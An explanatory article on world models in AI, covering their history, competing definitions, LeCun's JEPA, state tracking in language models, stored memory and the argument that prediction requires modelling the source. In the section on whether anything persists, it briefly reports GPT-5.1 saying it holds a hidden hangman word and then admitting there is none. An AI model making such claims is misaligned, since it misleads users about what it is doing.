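# Learned world models in AI systems: what an internal representation that predicts what comes next does and does not imply

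## What "world model" means

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal representation of some part of the world that a system can use to predict it. The idea is older than AI and comes from psychology and control engineering. It has become a central topic because the largest AI systems learn by prediction. Language models predict text, and video models predict images. Researchers disagree about what such a system must contain to predict as well as it does. They also disagree about whether having a world model would mean that it understands anything, can plan, or has goals. Some of the disagreement is about what the term means. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from the company founded by computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, describes the term as among the most "overloaded" in AI.

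### Networks, states and actions

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and passes the results on. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer over a very large number of examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are called activations, and they change with each input.

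Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained mostly to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and training raises the probability that the network gives to the token that actually comes next. To generate text, the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

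The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. A lift's state, for example, consists of the facts that affect what can happen next: its floor, its direction of travel, whether its doors are open, and which buttons are lit. Pressing a button is an action, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A transition model is a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and an action, written p(next state | state, action). If the lift is at floor 3 with its doors shut and someone presses 7, a good transition model assigns most of the probability to "moving up from 3" and a little to "stuck at 3".

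A passenger in a lift with a broken display cannot see the state and has only observations, such as a jolt, a chime or the corridor when the doors open. The best the passenger can do is keep a belief state, a probability for each possible floor given everything observed so far. Suppose the passenger thinks floors 3 and 4 are equally likely, and the lift then rises one storey. Floors 4 and 5 are now equally likely. The doors open and the passenger smells coffee, which is noticeable nine times in ten on floor 5 and one time in ten on floor 4. The passenger should now be 90 per cent sure of floor 5. Moving the probabilities up one floor uses the transition model, and revising them after the smell uses knowledge of how states produce observations. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, builds the whole subject on this loop of state, observation and action, known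 as a partially observable Markov decision process.

### From Craik to deep learning

The usual starting point is *The Nature of Explanation*, a short book by the Scottish psychologist Craik (1943), which proposed that thinking works by imitation. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will hold translates the bridge into symbols, derives further symbols by reasoning, and translates the result back into a claim about the bridge. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine made of pulleys and levers, already did something similar. It looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations in the way the tide does and so predicts the height of the water. Craik defined a model as any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. An organism that carried a "small-scale model" of reality "and of its own possible actions" could try out alternatives in its head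 and react to situations before they arose. Craik added that every working model breaks down somewhere, because it differs from what it imitates.

Psychologists took the idea in two directions. Philip Johnson-Laird developed a theory that people reason by building and manipulating mental models. *What are mental models?* traces this approach back beyond Craik to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1896. Others studied navigation. Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that rats learn a "cognitive map" of a maze, not just a string of turns. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat's hippocampus, now called place cells, that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser's group described grid cells, which each fire when the rat is at any point of an imaginary triangular lattice covering the floor. An experimenter can work out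 where the rat is from the firing of these cells, and researchers now look for similar representations in artificial networks.

Early AI programs had world models that people wrote by hand. SHRDLU, a system of the late 1960s, used one to answer questions about blocks on an imaginary table, but such models failed to scale to realistic settings, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks concluded in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date and contains every detail. He argued that a robot only has to sense it well and often enough. The robots gave his argument some support. One of them, Allen, treated each sonar echo as a force pushing it away from an obstacle and moved in the direction of the sum of these forces. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, chased moving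 objects without hitting them, using a control program that fitted on a single chip of 256 logic gates.

Sensors can't detect the result of an action that nobody has taken, though. A person waiting for a lift can read the display without remembering where the car was, but to choose between two buttons they need to know what each would do. Brooks did not rule out all representation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history of this work, quotes a clarification that a robot may contain "partial models of the world".

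Since the 1950s, control engineers had been using models that predict a system's next state from its current state and an action. Around 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber added a module called the "world model" to a neural controller, which learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018, David Ha and Schmidhuber made the term popular again with a system in which an agent practised inside a model it had learned. By then a network could learn its model from data, without the hand-coding that had held back systems like SHRDLU.

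### Four meanings

People now use "world model" for at least four things.

One meaning of "world model" is a state representation, a pattern inside a network that encodes the current state of the system it is predicting. For example, a network might read a lift's event log (door opened, motor on, chime) and predict the next entry. If some pattern in its activations tracks which floor the lift is on, the network has a state representation of the floor, even though nobody built one in. Researchers look for such patterns with a probe, a simple function trained to read a fact off the activations, and then alter the pattern to test whether the network uses it.

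Another meaning is the transition model, which predicts what would happen if someone pressed 7, or pressed 7 and then the alarm. The term also refers to whole systems built to generate simulated scenes. An interactive video model might start from a photograph of the lobby and produce the ride frame by frame as a user presses buttons. Here "world model" refers to the product, regardless of what happens inside it. Finally, people sometimes use the term for an explanatory theory that applies to new cases. A lift engineer who understands cables, counterweights, brakes and the program that sets the order of calls can work out what will happen during a power cut, or in a forty-storey building that has not been built.

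It is easy to have one of these without another. The floor display above the lift door accurately represents the lift's state but has no transition model. A table listing how often each next state followed each combination of state and button would be an excellent transition model of this one lift, but it would explain nothing and be useless in the building next door. The engineer has the theory but, when away from the building, doesn't know where the car is.

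Generated video can look right and still get the underlying scene wrong. In a clip of our lift, the steel panels might gleam correctly while the doors close on floor 3, the car goes up, and the doors open on the lobby. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a similar failure, in which a dog runs behind a love seat and comes out without its collar. World Labs gives the example of a computer-generated drone shot of a city whose buildings look flawless from above but fall apart when one tries to drive between them. Conversely, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models (2026)*, from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that a model can infer exactly the state it needs for a decision and still draw it badly. The paper also discusses GraphCast, a weather system that simulates the atmosphere by stepping its state forward in time but chooses no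 actions.

Saying that a system "has a world model" supports few conclusions until someone specifies which kind. The Shanghai team would reserve the term for systems that keep an internal representation of state, model how that state changes and make testable predictions. This definition excludes the floor display. Whether it includes video generators is undecided, because good pictures alone do not establish what the network tracks internally.

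### LeCun's architecture

The best-known proposal for deliberately building a world model comes from Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a design with a world model at its centre and separate modules for perception, memory, costs, action and overall control. The world model fills in facts about the present that perception misses and predicts future states, including those that would follow from a proposed series of actions (Meta AI, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, 2022).

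LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts abstract features, whereas a video generator predicts pixels and a language model predicts tokens. Let x be a short clip of passengers entering the lift and y the clip that follows. One network, an encoder, turns x into a list of numbers, s_x, and another turns y into s_y. A third network, the predictor, predicts s_y from s_x, and training reduces the distance between the prediction and the actual s_y. Because the predictor doesn't have to reproduce the pixels of y, an encoder can leave out details that are nearly impossible to predict and irrelevant to where the lift is going, such as the reflections in the steel and the folds of a coat, while keeping the floor, the speed and the position of the doors.

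Some uncertainty about the future does matter. In LeCun's example, a car approaching a fork in the road could take either branch. The predictor therefore gets an additional input, z, which here could be 0 for the left branch and 1 for the right. Varying z produces a set of plausible futures instead of a blurred average of them.

If both encoders produced the same constant for every clip, prediction would be perfect but the network would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the training method pushes s_x and s_y to carry as much information as possible about their clips, while making s_y easy to predict from s_x. It also minimizes the information in z, since the predictor could otherwise get the answer from z. A JEPA cannot easily turn its prediction back into an image. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* counts this as a real loss, because reconstructing the image is a good way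 to find out what a compressed representation has left out.

### Is a language model a world model?

LeCun gave two main reasons why larger language models would not be enough for human-level AI. The first was that their token-based method suits text but handles continuous signals poorly, because a network can list a probability for every word in a dictionary but not for every possible next moment of a video. The second was that these models could reason only in very limited ways, because they lacked abstract variables for exploring several interpretations of a situation or searching for a good course of action. Both reasons rested on his view that much of people's common-sense knowledge about the physical world comes from interacting with it and appears in no text.

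The second reason described the language models of 2022. It no longer describes what such models can do, because developers have since trained them to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. LeCun's overall position has not changed. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported from a Paris conference in July that LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI, still regards language models as useful but not as a route to real intelligence.

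Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper, replies that the contrast between language models and world models is a false one. A world model, on this account, is any combination of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a starting point. A language model fits the definition if one makes these choices:

- the state is the text so far;
- the only action is to append one token;
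- the transition function is the rule that appending token a to text s gives the text s followed by a.

Language models are then a special case of world models, and a very restricted one.

The argument is valid, but the transition function in this construction is trivial and does not need to be learned. As Dubois acknowledges, everything the network has learned is in the policy, the rule for choosing the next token. A program that typed random tokens would also qualify as a world model, because appending a token works the same way for it. The "world" here is only the text. If the text is about a lift, the definition does not require the network to represent the lift.

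Dubois's other argument is stronger. LeCun complains that language models deal in tokens and not in states, but this describes only their inputs and outputs. The activations in between may encode the state of whatever the text describes, and probes of networks trained on board-game moves have found such encodings. *Why We Need World Models for AGI (2026)* accepts this kind of evidence but argues that training doesn't guarantee a world model, because it rewards a network for assigning high probability to the right tokens, and a network can do that without modelling how one state leads to another. On either view, finding out whether a given network tracks the state a text describes requires experiments on its activations, and no definition of "world model" can settle it.

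The two camps are closer on where AI should go. Dubois agrees that the goal is planning with abstract, action-based world models and that current language models do not reach it, but describes a gradual path there. A network can learn from ordinary text to predict several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, then its own next internal state. The last step, to JEPA, is difficult because it needs records of an observation, an action and the observation that followed. Dubois estimates that there are about a billion such samples, compared with about ten trillion tokens of text.

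### Environment, agent, or both

The term "world model" is also ambiguous about what is being modeled. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes environment models, which predict observations from actions, agent models, which predict actions from observations, and joint models, which predict the record that the agent and environment produce together.

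Suppose a night porter uses the lift only between the ground floor and floor 2. An environment model must correctly predict what happens when someone presses 9. An agent model must correctly predict which button the porter will press, whatever the porter might see. A joint model only has to predict the log of the porter's nights, which contains no trips to floor 9.

Baltieri and colleagues make this exact by defining a state through prediction. In an environment model, two histories lead to the same state if they give the same probabilities for all future observations under every possible series of future actions. In a joint model, they lead to the same state if they give the same probabilities for the actions and observations that will actually occur. The two models can therefore need very different numbers of states. In the paper's example, the environment is a hidden switch with two positions.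 One action resets the switch by a fair coin toss, the other leaves it alone, and after each action a gauge shows the position with some chance of error, say one in ten. An observer who leaves the switch alone and keeps reading "1" becomes 90 per cent sure of the position, then 98.8, then 99.9, and so on without end. Each level of confidence gives a slightly different forecast, so a full environment model needs infinitely many states. But suppose a simple controller resets the switch, leaves it alone once or twice, and then resets it again. The observer never has more than three readings between resets, so their confidence can take at most seven values, and a finite joint model can predict everything that happens.

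Baltieri and colleagues prove that one can always derive from the joint model an environment model limited to the situations that occur, but that one cannot in general derive the unrestricted environment model. This matters for any network that learns from recorded behaviour, because the network may predict the record perfectly with a small internal model that contains nothing about what would have happened had the agent acted differently.

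Text reflects both the world and the people who write it. Suppose a tenant begins a letter to the building manager with "The lift has been stuck on floor". The lift's location affects the next word only through what the tenant believes. If the lift is at six but a faulty display has led the tenant to think it is at four, the next word will be "four". The tenant's aims also affect the letter, since someone hoping for a quick repair may add that an elderly neighbour is trapped inside. A network that predicts such letters makes fewer errors if its activations track the writer's knowledge, aims and manner as well as the condition of the lift. Training would therefore reward this tracking, but that does not show that a particular network does it.

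Zhu describes the same mixture in more general terms. Internet text describes events, including what people did and what happened as a result, so a single training objective can teach both how people choose actions and what those actions lead to. In the sentence "She pressed 7 and the doors opened on the roof terrace", predicting "7" calls for a model of the passenger, while predicting "roof terrace" calls for a model of the building.

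### Usage in late 2026

In reinforcement learning, "world model" still has a narrow meaning. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) define it as a learned transition function together with a predictor of rewards. They contrast this with a looser use of the term for any general-purpose simulator that supports reasoning about what might have happened. Zhu uses the term loosely, for any learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to help with understanding, prediction or decisions.

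Companies mostly use "world model" to mean a system that generates or simulates environments. World Labs sorts these systems by output. Renderers produce images for people to look at, simulators produce geometry and physics that other programs can compute with, and planners produce actions. The company calls Atlas, its system for generating and reconstructing three-dimensional worlds, a world model on its *Research & Insights* page. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates an environment frame by frame as a user moves through it. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 can produce video, predict the effects of actions, or output actions, depending on how users set it up. LeCun still uses the term for a predictor of abstract states that an agent can plan with. *From Generation to Simulation (2026)* finds that these approaches differ mainly in the space in which they predict (pixels, compact internal states or abstract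 features), and that work on each has drawn on the others since 2024.

Some language models are now called world models too. *Qwen-AgentWorld (2026)* presents a "language world model", a language model that simulates software environments such as a command line, a web browser or an Android phone so that other AI agents can practise in them. It takes a situation and an action and outputs the resulting situation. This makes it a transition model in the full sense, with real commands as its actions instead of appended tokens.

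Researchers who study the internals of language models usually use "world model" to mean a representation of state in the network's activations, whether or not anyone designed the network to have one. Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, takes a similar view. Kanazawa told Scientific American that a language model "already has a very good world model", but that people do not yet understand how it works. Kanazawa sees the open problem as how to build a system that keeps updating such a model from a continuous stream of new input.

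## Where a model persists: weights, working state and stored memory

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so anything the system represents about a new situation has to be in its activations or in notes that a program saves outside the network and adds to a later input.

Suppose a user types a short story in which Nadia puts the spare key in a drawer, then moves it to her grey coat before going out. The user asks where the key is. Answering takes general knowledge, for example that something moved to a coat is no longer in the drawer. That knowledge was in the weights before the user typed anything. The network computes the location of this particular key from the story, and the result exists only in the activations, as a working state. If the assistant has a memory feature, it may also save a note to a file, such as "Nadia's spare key: grey coat".

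The next day the user starts a new conversation and asks where Nadia's key is. The weights have not changed, but the new input doesn't contain the story, so nothing in the activations corresponds to the key's location. The system can at best say that it has no information, unless the note was saved. In that case, a program copies the note into the new input, and the network computes a new working state from that one line. The note never mentioned the drawer, so the system can no longer tell the user where the key was at first.

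| | Weights | Working state | Stored notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they hold in the example | How keys, coats and drawers generally behave | Where this key is | One line about the key |
| How long they last | Across all conversations | As long as the input | Until a person or program deletes them |
| What updates them | Further training, or direct editing of the numbers | Each new token | The user, a program, or the model through a memory tool |
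| What erases them | Retraining may weaken a piece of knowledge; deleting every copy of the weights removes it | The end of the conversation, or cutting the story from the input | Deleting or overwriting the file |
| Who can inspect them | Anyone with a copy, though the numbers are hard to interpret | Whoever runs the network, with tools such as probes | Anyone with access to the file, in plain words |

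The working state can be rebuilt after it is lost, because it depends only on the weights and the text. When someone reopens an old conversation, the network processes the saved text again and produces the same activations, or very nearly. Networks that process something other than prose also have working states. In a network trained on Manhattan taxi routes, for example, the working state is a record of the cab's recent positions.

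### Small models and human readers

Linguists use the term "entity tracking" for the ability to follow things through a story. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested this ability with stories much like Nadia's. In one, a character puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, and glances out of the window. Forty-eight native English speakers had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer a question about where an object ended up. After people who scored below 50 per cent on a task were excluded, the rest were right 75.3 per cent of the time when they typed the answer and 79.3 per cent when they chose between options. Typed accuracy fell from 87.2 per cent for one object in one place to 65.0 per cent for three objects with interleaved moves.

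The main test for the models compared the probabilities of two continuations. The character later picks up the object from the right place in one and from a wrong place in the other, so chance accuracy is 50 per cent. Pythia, a family of open models in eight sizes, improved from 53.5 per cent with 70 million weights to 89.6 per cent with 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion weights, made almost no errors even on the hardest stories, which had four objects and four containers. Replacing the objects with nonsense words like "kel", or with absurd ones like a volcano, changed accuracy by no more than 3 points, so the models were not just relying on where keys usually turn up.

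The comparison somewhat favors the models, because people answered from memory under time pressure, while a language model has the whole story in its input when it answers. The result also depends on the form of the test. Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster had earlier given models terse lists of operations on numbered boxes and asked what a given box contained. Text-only models with up to 175 billion weights failed, and the first to succeed was a model trained heavily on computer code. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that the box format measures something closer to running a program than to reading.

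### Carrying a state forward or recomputing it

A correct answer does not show how the network arrived at it. One possibility is that the network carries a state forward, updating it with each new piece of input:

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the latest sentence, s_{t−1} is the state before it and s_t is the state after it. In Nadia's story the state changes from "drawer" to "coat", and the model can discard the first sentence once it has used it to update the state. Recurrent networks, which dominated language processing before the transformer appeared in 2017, work this way.

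A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, passes every token up through a stack of layers. At each layer, the computation for a token can use results from the layer below for that token and all earlier ones. Nothing flows back down the stack, and later tokens never alter the results for earlier ones. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that if each state depends on the one before, it must be computed at least one layer higher, so a network that carried its state this way would eventually run out of layers. A network with 40 layers could make about 40 updates.

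Some tasks can be solved without simulating each step in turn. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to give the final order of a set of objects after a series of shuffles. Shuffles can be combined in groups, since a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃). One layer can merge neighbouring shuffles into pairs, the next can merge the pairs into fours, and so ten layers are enough for about a thousand shuffles. The trained networks did this, or used a variant that first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

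Alternatively, a network can work out the state only when a question requires it. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for a running state in ordinary pretrained models, using the box task. Seven boxes start with some contents, a list of operations adds, removes or moves objects, and the text ends with "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained two kinds of probe on the activations at that final "the". The first kind predicted which box each object was in, whichever box the question was about. In CodeLlama-13B, their accuracy on objects mentioned in the text stayed below 0.3, against about 0.12 for chance. The second kind predicted only whether an object was in the box in question, and their accuracy reached nearly 0.9, against 0.5 for chance. The model gathered the facts about Box 1 from the whole text, in parallel, after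 the question named that box, rather than keeping an inventory of all the boxes. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

A network can track the events in a story by keeping a running record or by working out the answer when asked. Similarly, a bank can keep a running balance or add up all the transactions when a customer asks, and the customer gets the same figure. Either method counts as tracking if the network's answer changes correctly when the story does. For example, if an extra sentence has Nadia put the key back, the answer should become "the drawer". If a probe finds no complete inventory after the last sentence, the network may still be tracking the story by the second method.

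The method does affect which errors occur. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama marked an object as removed without tying the mark to a particular box. Each object appeared only once in the original test, so this shortcut never caused a mistake, and the researchers then wrote cases in which it should. When the text included an instruction to remove a hat from Box 0 although the hat was in Box 3, CodeLlama wrongly omitted the hat from Box 3 in 84 per cent of cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 49 per cent. When an object was taken out of one box and later put in another, CodeLlama omitted it 62 per cent of the time and Llama only 1 per cent.

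Current models are much stronger, but long chains of dependent changes still cause trouble. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking tasks into four levels, which correspond to things a program can do with a variable:

- set it once (x = 4);
- overwrite it (x = 4, then later x = 2);
- update it from its own value (x = x + 5);
- swap it with another variable.

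Nadia's key is a case of overwriting, because only the last move matters. If she had repeatedly swapped the contents of the drawer and the coat, every swap would matter. The benchmark includes sequences of up to 64,000 changes. Frontier Gemini, Claude and GPT models do well on the two easier levels, but on the two harder ones their accuracy drops as the sequence gets longer, to nearly zero on the hardest problems. An agent that can write and run a program can avoid this problem by using the program to keep track of the state.

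Writing out intermediate steps helps for a similar reason. Once a state is in the text, it re-enters the network at the bottom layer, where every later computation can use it. Mozer and colleagues accept that this works but call it a "cop out" for inferences that people make without effort, such as working out which sense of "bank" a story about fishing uses.

### Represented but not used

In the box task, the network assembled the state because answering the question required it. Networks can also build a representation and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models a long string of unrelated words. The words came from a random walk on a hidden grid with one word in each square, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. The assignment of words to squares was arbitrary and new, so the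 weights could not contain it.

The layout nevertheless appeared in the activations. The researchers measured it with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the network's average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. The researchers divided it by the same sum over all pairs of words, and the result generally fell as the walk got longer in the four open models tested, three sizes of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2.

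After the walk, the prompt gave the models up to ten examples of a rule, each pairing a word with the word two squares below it, and then a new word to which they had to apply the rule. On a four-by-four grid, the best scores were about 40 per cent, both for this rule and for an easier one-square rule on which guessing any neighbour would score 33 per cent. When the researchers listed every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75 per cent, so the rule was not the main obstacle. When a probe can decode a representation in a given context, Lepori and colleagues call it deployable if it plays a causal part in the response and inert if it does not.

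GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which could write out long reasoning before answering, did better when the hidden layout was a line, but their performance fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models tested were almost perfect when given the coordinates. Their activations were not available, so it is unclear whether they failed to form a map or failed to use one.

Seven months later, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that worked examples raised accuracy in nine models from seven families. They gave each model up to 32 complete puzzles, each with its own walk, example pairs and answer, before the one it had to solve. The words, all names of fruit, were in different squares each time, so copying an earlier answer would not help. GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80 per cent with 32 worked examples, without writing out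 any reasoning.

Part of this gain does not come from the map. On a four-by-four grid, the example pairs and the question use 13 of the 16 fruits without repeating any, so a model that picks up this pattern has only three candidates left. Matsutani and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the walk, which destroys the layout information. The Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion weights, did nearly as well on the shuffled walk, which suggests that they relied mostly on elimination. The stronger commercial models did clearly worse, so they must have been using the order of the walk.

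The researchers also probed the smaller models and recovered the layout about equally well with and without demonstrations, so the demonstrations had not produced a better map. To test whether the models used the map, the researchers erased it from the activations and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions of the same size. The extra damage from erasing the map was greater with sixteen demonstrations than with none in all 15 combinations of model and layout, and significantly so in 12.

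This evidence is weaker than it looks from the count. In the smallest Qwen3 model on the four-by-four grid, erasing the map lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.117 without demonstrations and by 0.106 with sixteen, which is almost no change. Most of the difference came from the random erasure, which lowered it by 0.221 without demonstrations and by only 0.052 with them. The 14-billion-weight model gives better support, because the drop from erasing the map itself grew on all five layouts. The demonstrations probably lead models to use the map more, but only modestly in the models whose internals the researchers could examine.

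### Notes that go out of date

A stored note stays the same while the world changes, which is the opposite of a working state's weakness. Suppose the user mentions a week later that Nadia has given her grey coat to a charity shop. The note about the key is no longer safe to rely on, even though nobody has mentioned the key.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on 400 scenarios of this kind, in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it outright. Both remarks appear in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and each scenario comes with three questions. For Nadia's key, the questions might be whether the key is still in the coat, which coat pocket to check for it, and how a visitor could get into the flat. The last is the most natural and mentions neither remark. The systems tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several purpose-built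 memory programs, and the best got 55.2 per cent right overall. Systems often retrieved the newer remark but failed to act on it, much as the models in the grid experiments failed to use a map that was present in their activations.

Chao and colleagues propose revising related notes as soon as new information arrives, so the entry for the key would change when the coat leaves. There is a good case for keeping such a record if something updates it. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) is subtitled *Explicit State Outlasts Long Context*, but this holds only once the context exceeds a length that depends on the model reading it.

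### Whether anything continues

A representation can persist without being accurate or being used by the system. A persisting memory also doesn't imply that there is someone whose memory it is, although chatbots encourage that inference by talking as though they had things in mind. In a transcript from *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 says it is thinking of a five-letter word and rules out the letter A. When the user asks whether there really is a word, it replies that there is none and that it has no hidden place to keep one. A model's description of its own workings is poor evidence, and the claim that it has no hidden place is too strong, since activations from earlier tokens remain available to later ones and could in principle encode a word.

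Contradictory answers are better evidence. Mozer and colleagues asked a fast version of Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100. It answered "lower" to guesses of 60 and 41 and "higher" to 70, and no number fits all three answers. A version that writes out its reasoning before answering chose 42 and recorded it in that reasoning, but it answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

Even a state that persists and works as it should does not amount to a continuing subject. The weights last longest, but the same weights can run thousands of conversations at once, none with access to the others. A working state belongs to one conversation, but anyone can duplicate it by running the same text twice, then continue each copy with a different question. The note about Nadia's key outlasts the conversation, and a different company's model could read it the next morning and correctly answer "in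 the grey coat" without ever having processed the story.

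## Does accurate prediction require a model of the source?

Some researchers think that a network that predicts text well enough must end up with a model of whatever produced the text. The best-known version of the argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. In March 2023, according to the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he told NVIDIA's Jensen Huang that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network learning to predict it learns about the world behind it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, he said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

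- Text is a projection of the world, much as a shadow is a projection of an object.
- Predicting text very well requires recovering what produced it.
- Training rewards very good prediction.
- Therefore training gives the network a world model, which here means an internal representation of the things, people and events behind the text.

Sutskever gives the example of a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and says "the culprit is", and the next word is the name. To predict that word, a reader has to work out who did it.

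### What text shows and what training rewards

The claim that text is a projection of the world is mostly right. Sutskever points out that networks trained only on text rank red as closer to orange than to blue, though they have never received an image. Text conveys visual facts slowly, but trillions of words contain a lot of them. But a projection loses information. If nobody writes down the colour of a lift's cables, predicting text does not require a model to represent it.

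Training rewards better average prediction over all tokens, however the network achieves it. Suppose the next token in a detective novel names the culprit. A network that predicts the name with certainty gains log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, over one that gives six suspects equal probability, but only on one token in perhaps 100,000. A network could also get the name from the conventions of the genre, or from a review of the novel in its training data. However, tracking where characters were and what they know improves predictions throughout the novel and in many other texts, so the small gains add up. Training therefore favours modelling the source in general, without guaranteeing that a network will represent any particular fact about it.

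In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever still described the training data as the world projected by people onto text. But he said that it is very hard to understand how a model relies on that data, and that models generalise far worse than people do.

### A table that predicts perfectly

The remaining premise, that very good prediction requires recovering the source, is not true in general. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the counterexample of a program that predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table. Such a table is feasible because tic-tac-toe has 26,830 possible games, counting rotations and reflections as the same (*Markov Chain Neural Networks*, 2018). The program would never make a mistake, but saying that it had a model of the game would be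 unhelpful.

The table's rows are not connected to each other. Suppose X takes the centre, O takes a corner and X takes an edge. If X had taken the edge first and the centre second, the board would look the same, but the table has a separate row for each order. Correcting an error in one row would leave the same error in the other. A board position is a useful summary because many different games lead to it and continue from it in the same way, and the table contains no such summary.

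The usual reply is that a lookup table could not cover enough passages. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most long passages given to a language model are new, so a table would have no row for them. The network's capacity is also limited. A network with 100 billion 16-bit weights can store 1.6 trillion bits, less than one bit per token if it trains on ten trillion tokens. To predict well, it has to find regularities that many passages share.

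This reply rules out a plain table, but a network could use many methods that are more than a table and less than a model of the source. It might combine thousands of rules of thumb, each reliable for one kind of passage, or treat two situations as the same because they allow the same next moves. Either way, it could handle many new inputs correctly. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that it is often crucial to know whether good performance will carry over to inputs unlike those in the test. That depends on which rule the network has learned, and usually several rules fit the training data equally well.

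### Why a network might find the true variables

When several rules fit the data, neural networks tend to adopt simple ones, an example of inductive bias. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) works out what this tendency adds to the argument.

They begin with the known result that data alone cannot identify the hidden variables that produced the data. Suppose a photograph of a lift depends on two hidden facts: u is +1 if the lift is going up and −1 if it is going down, and w is +1 if the light is on and −1 if it is off. A network could represent u and w, or it could represent u and the product uw, which is +1 when the lift is going up with the light on or down with the light off. The second pair contains the same information, because u × uw = w, so the network could predict equally well with either pair.

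The two pairs differ in how simple they make each task. Zhang and colleagues measure the complexity of a function by its degree, the number of variables in the largest product it needs. The question "is the light on?" has degree 1 for a network that represents u and w, and degree 2 for one that represents u and uw. For the more unusual question "is uw equal to +1?", the degrees are reversed. They prove that if every possible task is equally likely, no choice of variables makes the tasks simpler on average. If tasks that are simple in the true variables are even slightly more likely, the simplest overall solution recovers those variables as the number of tasks grows, though possibly in a different order or with their signs flipped.

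For a single task, a direct route from input to answer is never more complex than a route through the hidden variables, so training a network on one narrow problem doesn't push it to learn them. The computation needed to work them out is worthwhile only when many tasks share the result. Zhang and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction meets this condition, since it amounts to solving many prediction problems at once.

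The theorem supports the idea that training on varied text leads towards the true source, but only under strong conditions. It assumes that the network finds the solution of lowest degree and that a few of the tasks have a hidden variable as their answer, although Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the second assumption is often unnecessary. The result also depends on the network's design, because a scrambled set of variables may be simpler than the true ones for a network built from unsuitable functions.

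In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers to predict the motion of thrown and colliding objects. In one version, they replaced some of the standard functions inside the network with x and x². Both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the modified version made smaller errors on objects with new speeds and sizes. The two networks had learned different rules, and this difference could not have been detected from their accuracy on the training data.

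### Belief states

The theorem also assumes that each observation fully determines the hidden variables. Observations often don't, and the best a predictor can then do is keep a belief state, like the passenger in the lift with the broken display.

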